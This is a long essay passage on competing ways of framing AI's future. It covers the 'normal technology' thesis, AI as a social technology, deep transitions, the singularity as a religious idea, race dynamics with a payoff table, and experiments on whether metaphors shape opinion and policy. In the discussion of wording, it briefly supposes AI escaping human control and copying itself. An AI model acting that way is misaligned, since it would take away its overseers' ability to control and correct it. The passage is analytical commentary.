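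*AI is not normal technology*, another reply, argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies. The essay grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but argues that AI might change what it means to be human more than any technology before it. It is correct that a technology can spread slowly without being normal, since farming spread slowly and still changed nearly everything about how people lived.

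Jotwell, a legal review site, predicted that people would misinterpret the word "normal" in "AI as Normal Technology", and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a more accurate title. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, objects to the label and treats it as rhetoric.

### Print, markets and bureaucracies

The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an interview with Narayanan, presented the debate as a choice between an "alien mind" and something similar enough to past revolutions that we have a road map. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans had already offered another possibility, that a large model is a way for people to use what other people know. They class it with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies.

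Markets and bureaucracies belong on the list because they, too, summarise what many people know. The price of wheat reflects the harvests, stores and needs of thousands of people who never meet. A tax office reduces a family's year to a few boxes on a form. Both summaries lose most of the detail, but they let strangers coordinate. A language model compresses a vast amount of writing into something that anyone can query. *AI as Social Technology* describes such models as remarkably good statistical models of human language. It calls tales of all-powerful machines "not nearly weird enough", because the real possibilities are messier and some of the strangeness is already here.

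Comparing AI to print raises questions that comparisons to steam and electricity don't. Readers of a summary need to know who made it and what it leaves out, and the people whose writing went into it may want payment. Rules can also come long after the technology, as when Britain passed the first copyright statute in 1710, about 250 years after Gutenberg printed his Bible. Farrell's *Understanding AI as a social technology* contrasts the comparison with print with the views in *AI 2027* and in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay.

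AI agents are a harder case, because a book does nothing until somebody reads it, whereas an agent can write to strangers, spend money and run programs for hours. Farrell and his co-authors could point out that markets and bureaucracies also produce results that nobody chose, such as a crash in share prices. But a bureaucracy is made up of people and stops when they go home, while a group of agents can carry on without them.

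The results in mathematics are another problem for the comparison with libraries, which don't prove theorems. In 2026, AI systems proved hundreds of theorems that were in no library. Their proofs build on centuries of other people's work, but so do those of human mathematicians, so this doesn't distinguish a model from a mind.

Evans's later work fits the comparison with print less well. In the 2025 article, AI is something that people in a society use to learn from each other. In 2026, Evans and two other researchers predicted a society of billions of people and trillions of AI agents, in which the agents are themselves members. The comparison still works quite well for a chatbot that answers questions, but an agent that acts alone is closer to a new employee in the bureaucracy than to its filing system.

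### When many systems change their rules together

Steam, electricity and print are all single technologies, or nearly so. In *Deep Transitions*, Schot and Kanger (2016) instead study socio-technical systems, the combinations of machines, firms, laws and habits that supply a society with things like food, energy and transport. They think that systems with little else in common share basic rules, which they call meta-rules. Since the industrial revolution, these have included heavy use of fossil fuels and the assumption that nature can supply any amount of material and absorb any amount of waste. A deep transition is a connected series of changes in many systems that also changes their meta-rules.

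The theory builds on the work of the economist Carlota Perez, who divides the period since the start of the industrial revolution into five surges of 40 to 60 years. Each had a cheap new input, such as coal or oil, along with new products and infrastructure. But a surge takes off only when people adopt a new common-sense way of organising any business. Factory owners, for example, had electric motors for decades before they redesigned their factories around them.

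Schot and Kanger treat all five surges as parts of one deep transition, the rise of industrial society. They suggest that a second has been emerging in small niches since the 1970s, as people respond to the environmental damage and inequality left by the first. It could take more than a century and is not guaranteed to succeed.

Perez dates the latest surge, in information technology, from the first microprocessor in 1971. Surges last 40 to 60 years, so this one should end between 2011 and 2031, and AI could be its final phase or the start of a sixth surge. The theory is more useful for asking whether AI changes any rule that many systems share. A data centre that burns gas to raise office productivity follows the old rules, only faster. But hospitals, banks, courts and airlines all assume that some person is answerable for each important decision. If AI agents made most of those decisions,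 that assumption could fail in all of them at about the same time, and studies of adoption in a single industry would miss it.

Schot and Kanger call their account an "extended adventurous hypothesis" and acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether such long waves exist. Five cases are not many, and a process that takes over a century is very hard to test while it is going on.

### Forecasts and figures in 2026

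In their joint statement, the team that called AI normal and the team that called it abnormal expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Within a year of the statement, an OpenAI model had completely solved more than 200 open problems in mathematics. If mathematics counts as science, both teams underestimated AI.

AI agents have done less well at open-ended research, where there is no answer to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reported in November that they had asked leading agents to carry out open-ended AI research and that expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They see a widening gap between AI performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. This is consistent with their view that success in tests is a poor guide to success at work. They plan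 to repeat the exercise with better models, however, and the result could change quickly.

AI companies are the best place to look for fast adoption, as the AI Futures Project argued. By October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, while its engineers delivered eight times as much code. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect bottlenecks to produce such a gap. But the AI Futures Project would also expect a doubling at an early stage among AI companies, the adopters that matter most to *AI 2027*. The joint statement had predicted that partial automation would speed up research "but not dramatically so", without specifying whether a doubling would be dramatic.

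For the wider economy, the most useful figure is the share of work hours in which people use AI. In a talk, Narayanan cited a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The study's estimate of the gain in labour productivity was 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that AI made people 25% more productive while they used it. At that rate, a 10% gain would require people to use AI for 40% of work hours. The AI Futures Project replied that hours of use would rise quickly, and that hours can understate AI's importance, since an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session.

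The historian of technology Lee Vinsel agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about adoption. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk from November, Vinsel (2026) argued that people were taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". But adoption can look normal for different reasons. People may be slow to change their habits, or they may use AI for small tasks because it isn't yet reliable enough for large ones. If reliability is the obstacle, adoption could speed up suddenly when the models improve. Barriers can also remain after the technical problem is solved. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, complain of resistance to self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

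We can't yet use employment figures to tell which side is right, because both expected people to keep doing most jobs until at least early 2029. Forecasts for single occupations are easier to check. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides show US projections in which demand for radiologists grows for decades. He suggests that a job may be more than a list of tasks that AI can take over one at a time.

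Some economists don't want to wait for clearer figures. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement of 13 July 2026 (Görgen, 2026, *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*). People can share this urgency without expecting a century of progress in a decade. British industry grew slowly by that standard during the industrial revolution, and its workers still gained little for about sixty years.

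## Is the singularity a religious idea, and is it inevitable?

Some critics think the singularity belongs in the history of religion rather than in the history of technology with steam and electricity. They call it "the rapture of the nerds", after the belief of some Christians that God will soon lift the faithful up to heaven. Other critics object mainly to the claim that nobody can stop it. The two objections are connected, because someone who thinks God or evolution has already settled the future has little reason to ask who is making the decisions.

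### Purified bodies and uploaded minds

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci worked out the comparison most carefully. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three main elements in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: alienation from the present world, a longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found the same three in popular books by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. For them, the body causes the alienation because it learns slowly, forgets and dies. The new world is virtual. People would enter it by "uploading" their minds, copying the patterns of their brains into computers, and would live on there as software. Moravec also expected future minds to bring back the dead by simulating them.

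In ancient apocalyptic texts, the end is near and God has already decided how it will turn out. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) pointed out that Moravec and Kurzweil give God's role to evolution, which they believe will inevitably and soon overcome the limits of the body. Kurzweil himself called his work a "spiritual quest", so Geraci didn't accuse them of hiding anything.

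Later critics added a fourth element to Geraci's three, a chosen few who see the end coming. Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, wrote the book *More Everything Forever* (2025) about the beliefs of technology billionaires. He described them to Hendrix (2025), in the interview *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, as true believers who think they have special knowledge of the future and won't have to worry about death once the AI arrives. In his Guardian article *Tech oligarchs are gambling our future on a fantasy*, Becker traced their ideas back through science fiction to Christian movements of about 1900, with AI now in place of God and space in place of paradise.

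*Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All* (Kahn, 2026) applies the comparison with religion to individual texts. Elon Musk predicted that money won't matter in 2036, and Kahn compares him to a preacher who announces the millennium and then passes round the collection plate. The comparison may explain the forecast's appeal, but the forecast is about the economy, and anyone can check it in 2036. Kahn's other main example is Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper on whether we live in a computer simulation, whose operators could reward or punish us as gods would. Kahn says Bostrom thought it more likely than not that we do, but Bostrom argued only that one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run such simulations, almost none choose to run them, or we are almost certainly in one.

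The religious comparison fits some writers much better than others. Kurzweil promises eternal life and says when it will come. I. J. Good's argument that machines could design better machines involves no heaven or resurrection. Researchers who fear extinction think the outcome depends on what people do beforehand, whereas in the ancient religious texts people can't change it.

Geraci also claims that Jewish and Christian beliefs about the apocalypse caused this picture of AI. He supports this with a comparison to Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced their first robots, and where a well-known roboticist wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. People there treated robots as part of the sacred side of ordinary life rather than as a way to escape from the body. The contrast is suggestive, but Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion,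 so a single comparison can't show which difference mattered.

### What a resemblance can show

A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed that the universe began as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who gave the Big Bang its name, distrusted the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis. In the 1960s astronomers detected radiation left over from the early universe, and most of them concluded that Lemaître was broadly right.

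People have made the same mistake about opponents of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology. One supporter of the movement approvingly quoted a claim that its prominent opponents were all religious. The New Atlantis, a journal that publishes such opponents, replied that labelling an argument religious "does not amount to a refutation".

Bringsjord (2011) made a more serious charge, that people believe in the singularity on faith, without the proof or observation required in science. If so, the belief could still be true, but others would have no reason to share it. The charge is weaker now than it was in 2011, because researchers can measure how much AI speeds up AI research. It still applies to anyone certain of a runaway, since those measurements don't show whether the acceleration will compound.

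The resemblance to religion is more useful as a warning about bias. In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, Hughes (2008) studied movements that expect a sudden transformation of the world, including revolutionary socialism and fascism, which claimed not to need the supernatural. Hughes found that such movements tend to overestimate or underestimate the risk of catastrophe and to become fatalistic about reducing it. Knowing this can help people separate a sound estimate of the risk from the emotions around it. These biases are a reason to recheck an estimate rather than ignore it.

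Kurzweil's prediction may involve wishful thinking. He was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the singularity, so it is fair to ask whether he would find his argument as convincing if the predicted year were 2145. Even so, the argument has to be judged on the data on computing.

Fearful predictions need checking too. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) notes that Geoffrey Hinton has attributed his worry about extinction to being "mildly depressed". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone this decade above 10%. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) reports the complaint that he seems to have chosen the number arbitrarily. Hubinger could help settle that by showing how he arrived at the figure, but examining his mood would not settle it.

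Becker's best argument is about energy rather than religion. If energy use keeps growing by 3% a year, it will double about every 23 years and, in roughly three centuries, exceed the energy of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Endless growth on this planet is therefore impossible. But a limit three centuries away is no evidence against superintelligence in the next ten years. In 2025 Becker was confident that human-level AI wasn't coming soon, and that confidence looks less justified after a year in which machines solved famous problems in mathematics.

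Critics can also accuse people who trust in steady progress of religious thinking. Kevin Kelly told Gilman that people expect AI either to bring heaven on earth or to kill us all, with nothing in between, "which seems kind of silly to me". Kelly, who is religious himself, expects things to get slightly and unevenly better, with new problems at every step. But some events have no middle outcome. An asteroid, for example, either hits the Earth or misses it. The expectation of gradual improvement also has religious roots, among Christians who believed that providence was slowly perfecting the world.

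Sceptics who prefer S-curves can also trust them too much. In 2005 Theodore Modis, who had used an S-curve to argue that change was already slowing, fitted one to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72%. Fisher and Severini put internet use in the United States at about 92% and still rising. Modis had offered his figure only as a rough guide, but his curve still put the limit too low.

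### Rival philosophies of history

Mark Fisher and John Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, think that arguments about the future of AI are mostly arguments about history. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil regard the change as certain, while weak ones such as Bostrom regard it as likely. Strong skeptics think that nobody can usefully forecast technology over the long run. Weak skeptics such as Modis make long-run forecasts, but use a different curve from the transformationalists.

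Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions:

1. Can intelligence exist outside biology, and could we recognise it if it did?
2. How far back should forecasters look, and how far ahead can they see?
3. Do innovations arrive faster than the bottlenecks that hold them up?

On the last question, they expect a singularity if innovations outpace bottlenecks, steady growth if the two keep pace, and stagnation if bottlenecks win.

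They hold that science can't prove an answer to any of the three. This is most convincing for the choice of time frame. Kurzweil starts with the Big Bang, while the economist Daron Acemoglu refused to forecast more than ten years ahead, and people who choose such different time frames can accept all the same facts and still disagree. It is less convincing for bottlenecks, because economists can measure how much research each improvement takes, even if the present figures are poor. The first question matters less than it seems to, because a machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be just as valid even if philosophers never agreed on whether the machine truly understood it.

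Fisher and Severini also stress how much a transformationalist has to establish. If each of three independent assumptions has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only 51%. They overstate the requirements slightly by including exponential progress, since slower progress would be enough if it lasted until machines could do most human work.

Their strongest argument is about how certainty spreads. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's reasoning and relied on surveys of experts. But about 68% of the respondents in the more recent survey came from conferences that the survey's organisers had run, so many of them probably already took the idea seriously. Bostrom's cautious probabilities may therefore have been based partly on the certainties he wanted to avoid.

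### Who gains from the story?

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, focuses on money and power rather than philosophy. O'Sullivan describes a "manufacture of inevitability" in which executives announce that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does. Investors then fund it, researchers move to the companies that build it, and governments delay regulation for fear of falling behind. Other kinds of AI get less money, so the future comes to match the prediction.

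He thinks the story helps the companies by justifying enormous investments, such as the $13 billion Microsoft put into OpenAI, and by making the executives who warn of disaster seem indispensable for preventing it. Meanwhile, he argues, politicians neglect people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose handheld devices dictate their movements, or moderators who view violent material so that AI can learn to filter it.

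O'Sullivan's account of how investment makes a prediction come true is persuasive, but it partly undermines his suggestion that the prediction is empty. If enough money and talent can produce superintelligence, it is possible, and the companies' warnings deserve an answer. Neither a motive to believe something nor its resemblance to a religious idea shows that it is false. An epidemic, for example, may be real even though a vaccine maker profits from warnings about it.

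Some of the people who give these warnings are worse off for it. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) quotes his statement that the companies are "gambling with our lives" and that senior staff express more fear in private than in public. Some people thought even this was a publicity stunt.

O'Sullivan also argues that forecasters keep postponing the date they predict for human-level AI, so it is always near enough to attract investment but too far off for anyone to be held to account. That is true of many forecasts since the 1950s, but Vinge and Kurzweil, who made the best-known forecasts about the singularity, did not change their predicted dates.

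### Sentences with no people in them

Claims that nobody can stop AI often depend on their wording. The table lists five common images and the people each one leaves out or constrains.

| Image | Typical sentence | The same claim with people in it |
|---|---|---|
| Wave | AI will sweep through the job market | Employers will replace staff with AI where it saves money and the law allows it |
| Exponential | Computing power for AI is growing exponentially | Investors pay a few companies to buy far more chips every year |
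| Evolution | AI is evolving beyond our control | Companies release systems that they can't reliably control |
| Singularity | We are approaching the singularity | Companies are trying to automate AI research and may succeed |
| Race | America and China are racing to superintelligence | Officials and executives in both countries hurry because they expect the others to |

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, chose the image of a wave for the title of his book *The Coming Wave* (2023). People can build a wall against a wave or move to higher ground, but they can't stop it. Fisher and Severini object that he treats technology as a single thing with a fate of its own. He does discuss costs, demand and the incentives of chief executives, all of which people can change, so his explanation fits the title badly.

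"Exponential" can accurately describe measurements, but it misleads when someone treats the curve as the cause of the growth. Sam Altman did this in 2021 when he wrote that technological progress follows an exponential curve and called the resulting future "unstoppable". A "singularity" sounds like a place we are travelling towards, so the word draws attention to how far away it is rather than to who is building it. "Evolution" also leaves people out, which is appropriate if the AI has escaped human control and copies itself.

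A race, by contrast, has participants who can be blamed, and Coxon was blaming the companies for a choice when he wrote that they were "racing". But the image leaves them few options, because a runner who slows down loses. It also assumes a finish line and a prize for whoever crosses it first. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of Becker's book, reports that prominent people in the Biden administration expected AI to start improving itself soon and thought that if America stayed a couple of years ahead until then, it would gain a lasting advantage. According to Farrell, this was the main reason they denied China the most advanced chips. If rivals can catch up within months, being first brings no lasting advantage, and the case for hurrying is much weaker.

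### Can anyone stop alone?

"Inevitable" can mean that superintelligence will arrive whatever people do, or that no single company or country can prevent it. The first claim is false if everyone who could build it can choose not to. The second may well be true, and changing the vocabulary won't make it false. Samuel Marks, another researcher at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by saying that alarm is greatest among those who work most closely with AI, and that competition keeps them building it. Gilman calls this a "security dilemma", in which each side builds because it expects the others to.

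Whether such a dilemma has a way out depends on what the competitors want. Suppose that two companies can each hold back or race, and that one of them values the outcomes like this:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 8 | 4 |

If p is the probability that the other company holds back, then holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p). Holding back is better when p is above two thirds. A company with these payoffs will hold back if it trusts its rival enough, and will race if it has heard often enough that its rival can't be stopped. Talk of inevitability can therefore help cause the race, as Fisher and Severini say. But if winning alone is worth 12 instead of 8, racing is better at every value of p, so trust doesn't help and only penalties would.

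The attempts at restraint in late 2026 look more like the first case, though the evidence is thin. Anthropic offered to wait 14 days before using new models to improve later ones, whether or not its competitors did the same. OpenAI's proposed limits on capability would require a much larger sacrifice, and it presented them as something for the companies to agree on together. This is what we would expect if competition were a real obstacle, because a company would then make small sacrifices alone but large ones only if its competitors did too. Both offers date from November, so nobody can tell yet whether either will hold once keeping it means losing the lead.

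The proposals also show that executives who describe the future as unstoppable can still imagine stopping, at least if their rivals stop too. Altman called the future "unstoppable" in 2021, but by the end of November 2026 he was asking for limits.

Competitors have agreed to limit a technology before, when they could check on one another. In 1963, in the middle of an arms race, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. A limit on AI training is more like a ban on underground tests, since outsiders can't measure what a company is training unless it lets them in.

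## Do metaphors change what people think and what governments do?

People who object to calling AI a wave or a race assume that the word affects what others believe and do. Psychologists have tested that assumption most thoroughly with metaphors for crime. Their first experiments found a large effect, but later ones found a smaller effect or none.

### Is crime a beast or a virus?

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, began by asking 28 people how to deal with a real beast or a real virus in a city. Everyone who imagined a beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it, while everyone who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. The two psychologists then gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the invented city of Addison. The crime figures were the same in every report, but half the students read that crime was a wild beast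 preying on the city and half read that it was a virus infecting the city.

The students then proposed solutions. Of those who had read about a beast, 74% favoured enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of those who had read about a virus. The rest favoured reforms, such as better schools or more jobs. Four more experiments, with people recruited online, varied how and where the word appeared.

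| How people met the metaphor | People | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several matching words in the report | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| One word in the first sentence | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| The word by itself, before a report without it | 235 | 64% | 65% |
| One word in the first sentence, then a choice of four topics to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
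| One word in the last sentence, then the same choice | 172 | 31% | 36% |

The word "virus" or "beast" made no difference when people saw it apart from the report or at the end of it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor shapes how readers understand what follows. When readers come to a phrase about the city's weakened defence systems, they may think of an immune system if they have read "virus", or a broken fence if they have read "beast". Hardly anyone noticed this effect. In the first experiment, only 3% of the students said the metaphor had influenced them most, and the vast majority chose the crime figures.

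These experiments had no neutral version of the report, so *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) added one that called crime a "problem". It found no effect of the metaphor in any of its four experiments, one with 253 people in the Netherlands and three with 259, 252 and 1,026 people in the United States. Participants ranked five measures against crime, and their score was the number of enforcement measures in their top two. In the largest experiment, the average score was 1.05 after "beast", 1.09 after "virus" and 1.10 after "problem".

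Reading about crime did seem to affect people's views, whichever word they read. In the two experiments that also asked for views beforehand, the average score rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States. Part of that rise may come from a change in the questions, because people first ranked measures for their country's top ten cities and then for a single city where crime was soaring.

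Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the null result depended on how Steen and colleagues had counted one of the five measures, neighbourhood watch programmes combined with community outreach. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people had rated this measure at 59 in 2011 and 37 in 2014. They combined part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one of their own and looked at the first choices of all 876 people. If neighbourhood watch counts as enforcement, 54% of the "beast" readers and 61% of the "virus" readers chose enforcement, the opposite of what the theory predicts. If it counts as reform, the figures are 34% and 30%, a difference in the predicted direction.

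The newer ratings are a good reason to count neighbourhood watch as reform, but an effect is fragile if its direction depends on how one answer is classified. The effect is also small. A raw gap of 4 points would occur by chance in about one comparison in six, though Thibodeau and Boroditsky found it significant in a model that accounted for age, sex and politics. They then ran a cleaner test in which 521 people chose between more street patrols and better education. Among the "beast" readers, 61% chose patrols, compared with 53% of the "virus" readers.

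In 2011 the two psychologists reported that the metaphor made more difference than political party, since Republicans were only 8 points more likely than everyone else to favour enforcement (48% compared with 40%). In the experiment with 521 people, party made more difference, with Republicans and Democrats 22 points apart and the metaphor shifting answers by 8 points. A fair guess from all these experiments is that an early, well-chosen word moves opinion on crime by between 0 and 8 points.

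### Tools, thieves and doctors

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) present the largest collection of metaphors for AI in *From tools to thieves*. Between May 2023 and August 2024 they asked nearly 13,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like...", and kept 11,790 answers. The most common metaphors were a tool and a brain, at about 10% each, and a search engine, at 9%. Over the period, the share of metaphors that made AI sound human rose by 34%.

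People's metaphors for AI correlated with how much they trusted it. Background factors such as age, sex, ethnicity and how often people used AI accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the type of metaphor, and computer-generated ratings of how warm, competent and human the metaphor sounded, raised this to 21%. People who called AI a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and the 57 people who called it a thief trusted it less. But distrust may have produced the metaphor, since an illustrator who already distrusts AI companies for copying her work has good reason to call AI a thief. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data which caused which.

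They sorted the answers into 20 types, and none of these was an explosion, a singularity or an industrial revolution. The closest was a force that will shape the future, at 5%, which included a comparison with the arrival of smartphones. This doesn't show that the public ignores the grander metaphors, because the question was about how AI works, not what it will do to the world.

Experiments can test whether wording changes what people think, because the researchers decide who reads which words. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) tested whether people blame an AI system more when it is the subject of the sentence. In the study, 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", which gave dangerous medical advice. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" a harmful cure. In the other, the company had created a system by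 which such a recommendation "was generated". On a scale from 1 to 100, the students rated the AI's responsibility at 50 on average in the first version and 49 in the second. They rated the company's responsibility at 72 and 69.

The study reports an effect of wording only in statistical models that let it vary with people's experience of AI. In those models, students with little experience blamed the AI more when it was the subject of the sentence. This is plausible, since people who know a subject well should depend less on how someone describes it. But half the students rated their experience at 10 out of 100 or below, so the study had few experienced students for comparison.

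### Wording or content?

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran a larger and more realistic test with 815 Americans. In the main comparison, 718 people read seven or eight pages of published articles about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. The researchers had edited the articles into two versions, one that described the systems in human terms and one that avoided doing so. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. The other 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophic dangers from AI.

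All participants answered questions before and after reading, which gave 13 measures of opinion on who is to blame when AI does harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, and whether it is good for society. The data favoured the conclusion that human-like wording made little or no difference on 12 of the 13 measures. The data were inconclusive on the remaining measure, whether AI will match human teachers.

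The warnings had a much clearer effect. After reading them, people were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The data on society were about 147,000 times as likely if opinion had shifted as if it hadn't. The result on testing is less certain because people answered different questions before and after reading the warnings. Surprisingly, the data were inconclusive on whether the warnings made people more worried about losing control of AI.

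Hou and colleagues suggest that a text's substance may matter more than its style. They also point out that people meet human-like descriptions of AI every day, so an effect too small to detect after one reading could build up over years. That is possible, but someone who relies on this argument cannot also cite the single-session experiments on crime as proof that words are powerful.

Campaigners already choose their words based on such tests. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises them to say that AI "echoes" and "amplifies" society's biases. The institute, an American think tank that studies wording for non-profit groups, wants people to see AI as a matter of social justice. Its advice rests partly on three surveys of 7,867 adults, conducted between July 2022 and March 2023. A paragraph built around the word "echo" produced a 1.75% rise in agreement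 that biased AI causes harm, which could easily be chance. A version that added sentences about powerful people's control over society produced a 6.5% rise.

It is doubtful whether the metaphor caused the effect. The comparison group read nothing, while the other groups read paragraphs stating outright that AI was causing real harm, which could have changed their views without the metaphor. The surveys also included an almost identical paragraph with "amplified" in place of "echoed". Comparing the groups that read these two versions would have tested whether the choice of metaphor mattered, but the FrameWorks Institute compared each group only with the people who had read nothing.

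In the institute's interviews, some people who had feared that AI would take over seemed reassured when they read that it isn't conscious. The institute regards this as a success because it moved the conversation away from "unrealized dystopian concerns". But a system can be dangerous without being conscious. The wording reassured people because they drew a bad inference from it, so a campaigner who cares about accuracy should hesitate to use it.

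### Emails to legislators

Schiff and Schiff, who run an AI governance lab at Purdue University, studied lawmakers instead of the public. In late 2021, they and a think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group got only a few lines about the think tank.

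Legislators who received a story were 30% more likely to engage than the control group. Expert information had about the same effect. The increase is relative, so if 10 in 100 legislators in the control group engaged, 13 in 100 of those who received a story did. Emails about economic competition and emails about social harm worked equally well.

Schiff and Schiff use "engage" to mean clicking on a link, or signing up for or attending an online seminar, which are much smaller steps than voting for a law. Also, a true story about an arrest is an example, not a metaphor. The experiment is good evidence that stories can get busy legislators' attention, but it doesn't show that stories change their minds.

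### An experiment on the word "singularity"

None of these studies compared "singularity" with "transition" or "normal technology". The results on crime are a poor substitute, because almost everyone knows what to do about a beast. It is much less obvious what people would want a government to do about a singularity. A good experiment could go like this:

1. Ask a separate group what each term brings to mind and what they would do about it. Many people may have no idea what a singularity is, and some may take "normal" to mean "unimportant".
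2. Write one factual page about what AI can do and how many people use it. Add a sentence saying that experts describe what is coming as a singularity, an evolutionary transition, the spread of a normal technology or, in the neutral version, a period of change.
3. Make a second set of pages that also spell out the claim behind each term, for example that nobody can foresee what happens after machines surpass us.
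4. Ask readers how far ahead governments can usefully plan, whether companies should limit the training of new models, and how much to spend on retraining workers.
5. Publish in advance how each answer will count, so that nobody has to argue afterwards about the equivalent of neighbourhood watch.
6. Ask the same people again a month later.

The comparison between the two sets of pages matters most. If the claim about foresight has an effect and the word "singularity" alone does not, people who worry about the metaphor should argue about the claim instead.

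The experiment would have to be large. Researchers need about 110 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 18 points, like the one in the first crime experiment, and about 1,600 per version for a gap of 5 points. Testing eight versions for the smaller gap would take about 12,800 people, roughly as many as Cheng and colleagues recruited.

### From a metaphor to a law

Even a reliable effect on readers would not show that metaphors change policy, because officials have advisers, budgets and voters to think about. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas set out how it could happen in *AI is Like…* (2023). Maas distinguishes five stages at which an analogy can shape what becomes of a technology:

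1. Inventors and companies decide what to build. A team that thinks of AI as an assistant will build something that takes orders.
2. Researchers decide which effects to study.
3. Governments decide which problems deserve their attention.
4. Officials settle the terms of the debate. If they call it an arms race, they are likely to invite generals.
5. Legislators and judges decide which rules apply, often by asking which older technology the new one resembles.

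Maas also collected 55 analogies for AI. Some describe what AI is or how it works, and others describe how people relate to it, what they use it for or what effects it has. Many of them suggest a policy. If AI is a tool, the person who misuses it seems responsible, and if it is a weapon, export controls seem natural. The survey helps anyone drafting a law notice which comparison they have been taking for granted, but it is not evidence that any of the analogies changed a decision.

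Courts provide some of the best evidence, because judges publish their reasons. In 1991 a federal judge in New York had to decide whether CompuServe, an early online service, was liable for a defamatory newsletter it carried. The judge compared the service to a library, which can't check every publication it holds, and CompuServe won. In 1995 a New York state court treated a competitor, Prodigy, as a publisher, which made it liable for what its users wrote. Congress objected, and in 1996 passed the law now known as Section 230, under which online services do not count as the publishers of their users' posts.

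In both cases the comparison determined which existing rule applied. But the facts also differed, because Prodigy removed offensive posts and so had more control over what appeared. A judge who had never thought of libraries or newspapers might have made the same distinction.

Outside the courts, showing that a metaphor accompanied a policy is usually much easier than showing that it caused one. Thibodeau and Boroditsky mention Ronald Reagan's "war on drugs" in the 1980s, which came with longer prison sentences. Reagan may have spoken of war because he already wanted longer sentences, or public fear of crime may have produced both the word and the policy. The same metaphor can also go with quite different policies. Richard Nixon had used similar language in 1971, and his government at first spent more on treatment than on enforcement.

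A crime-prevention programme in Chicago is a more convincing case. An epidemiologist ran it like the campaigns against AIDS and tuberculosis, trying to stop violence from spreading from person to person. The method came from the comparison with disease, and someone who thought of criminals as an enemy army would have had little reason to try it. But the epidemiologist's training may have shaped the programme more than the word "virus" did.

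### When the government changed the word

On 29 September 2026 an executive order directed US federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition. Any agency program for sorting letters that counted as AI before the order is therefore now called Super Intelligence.

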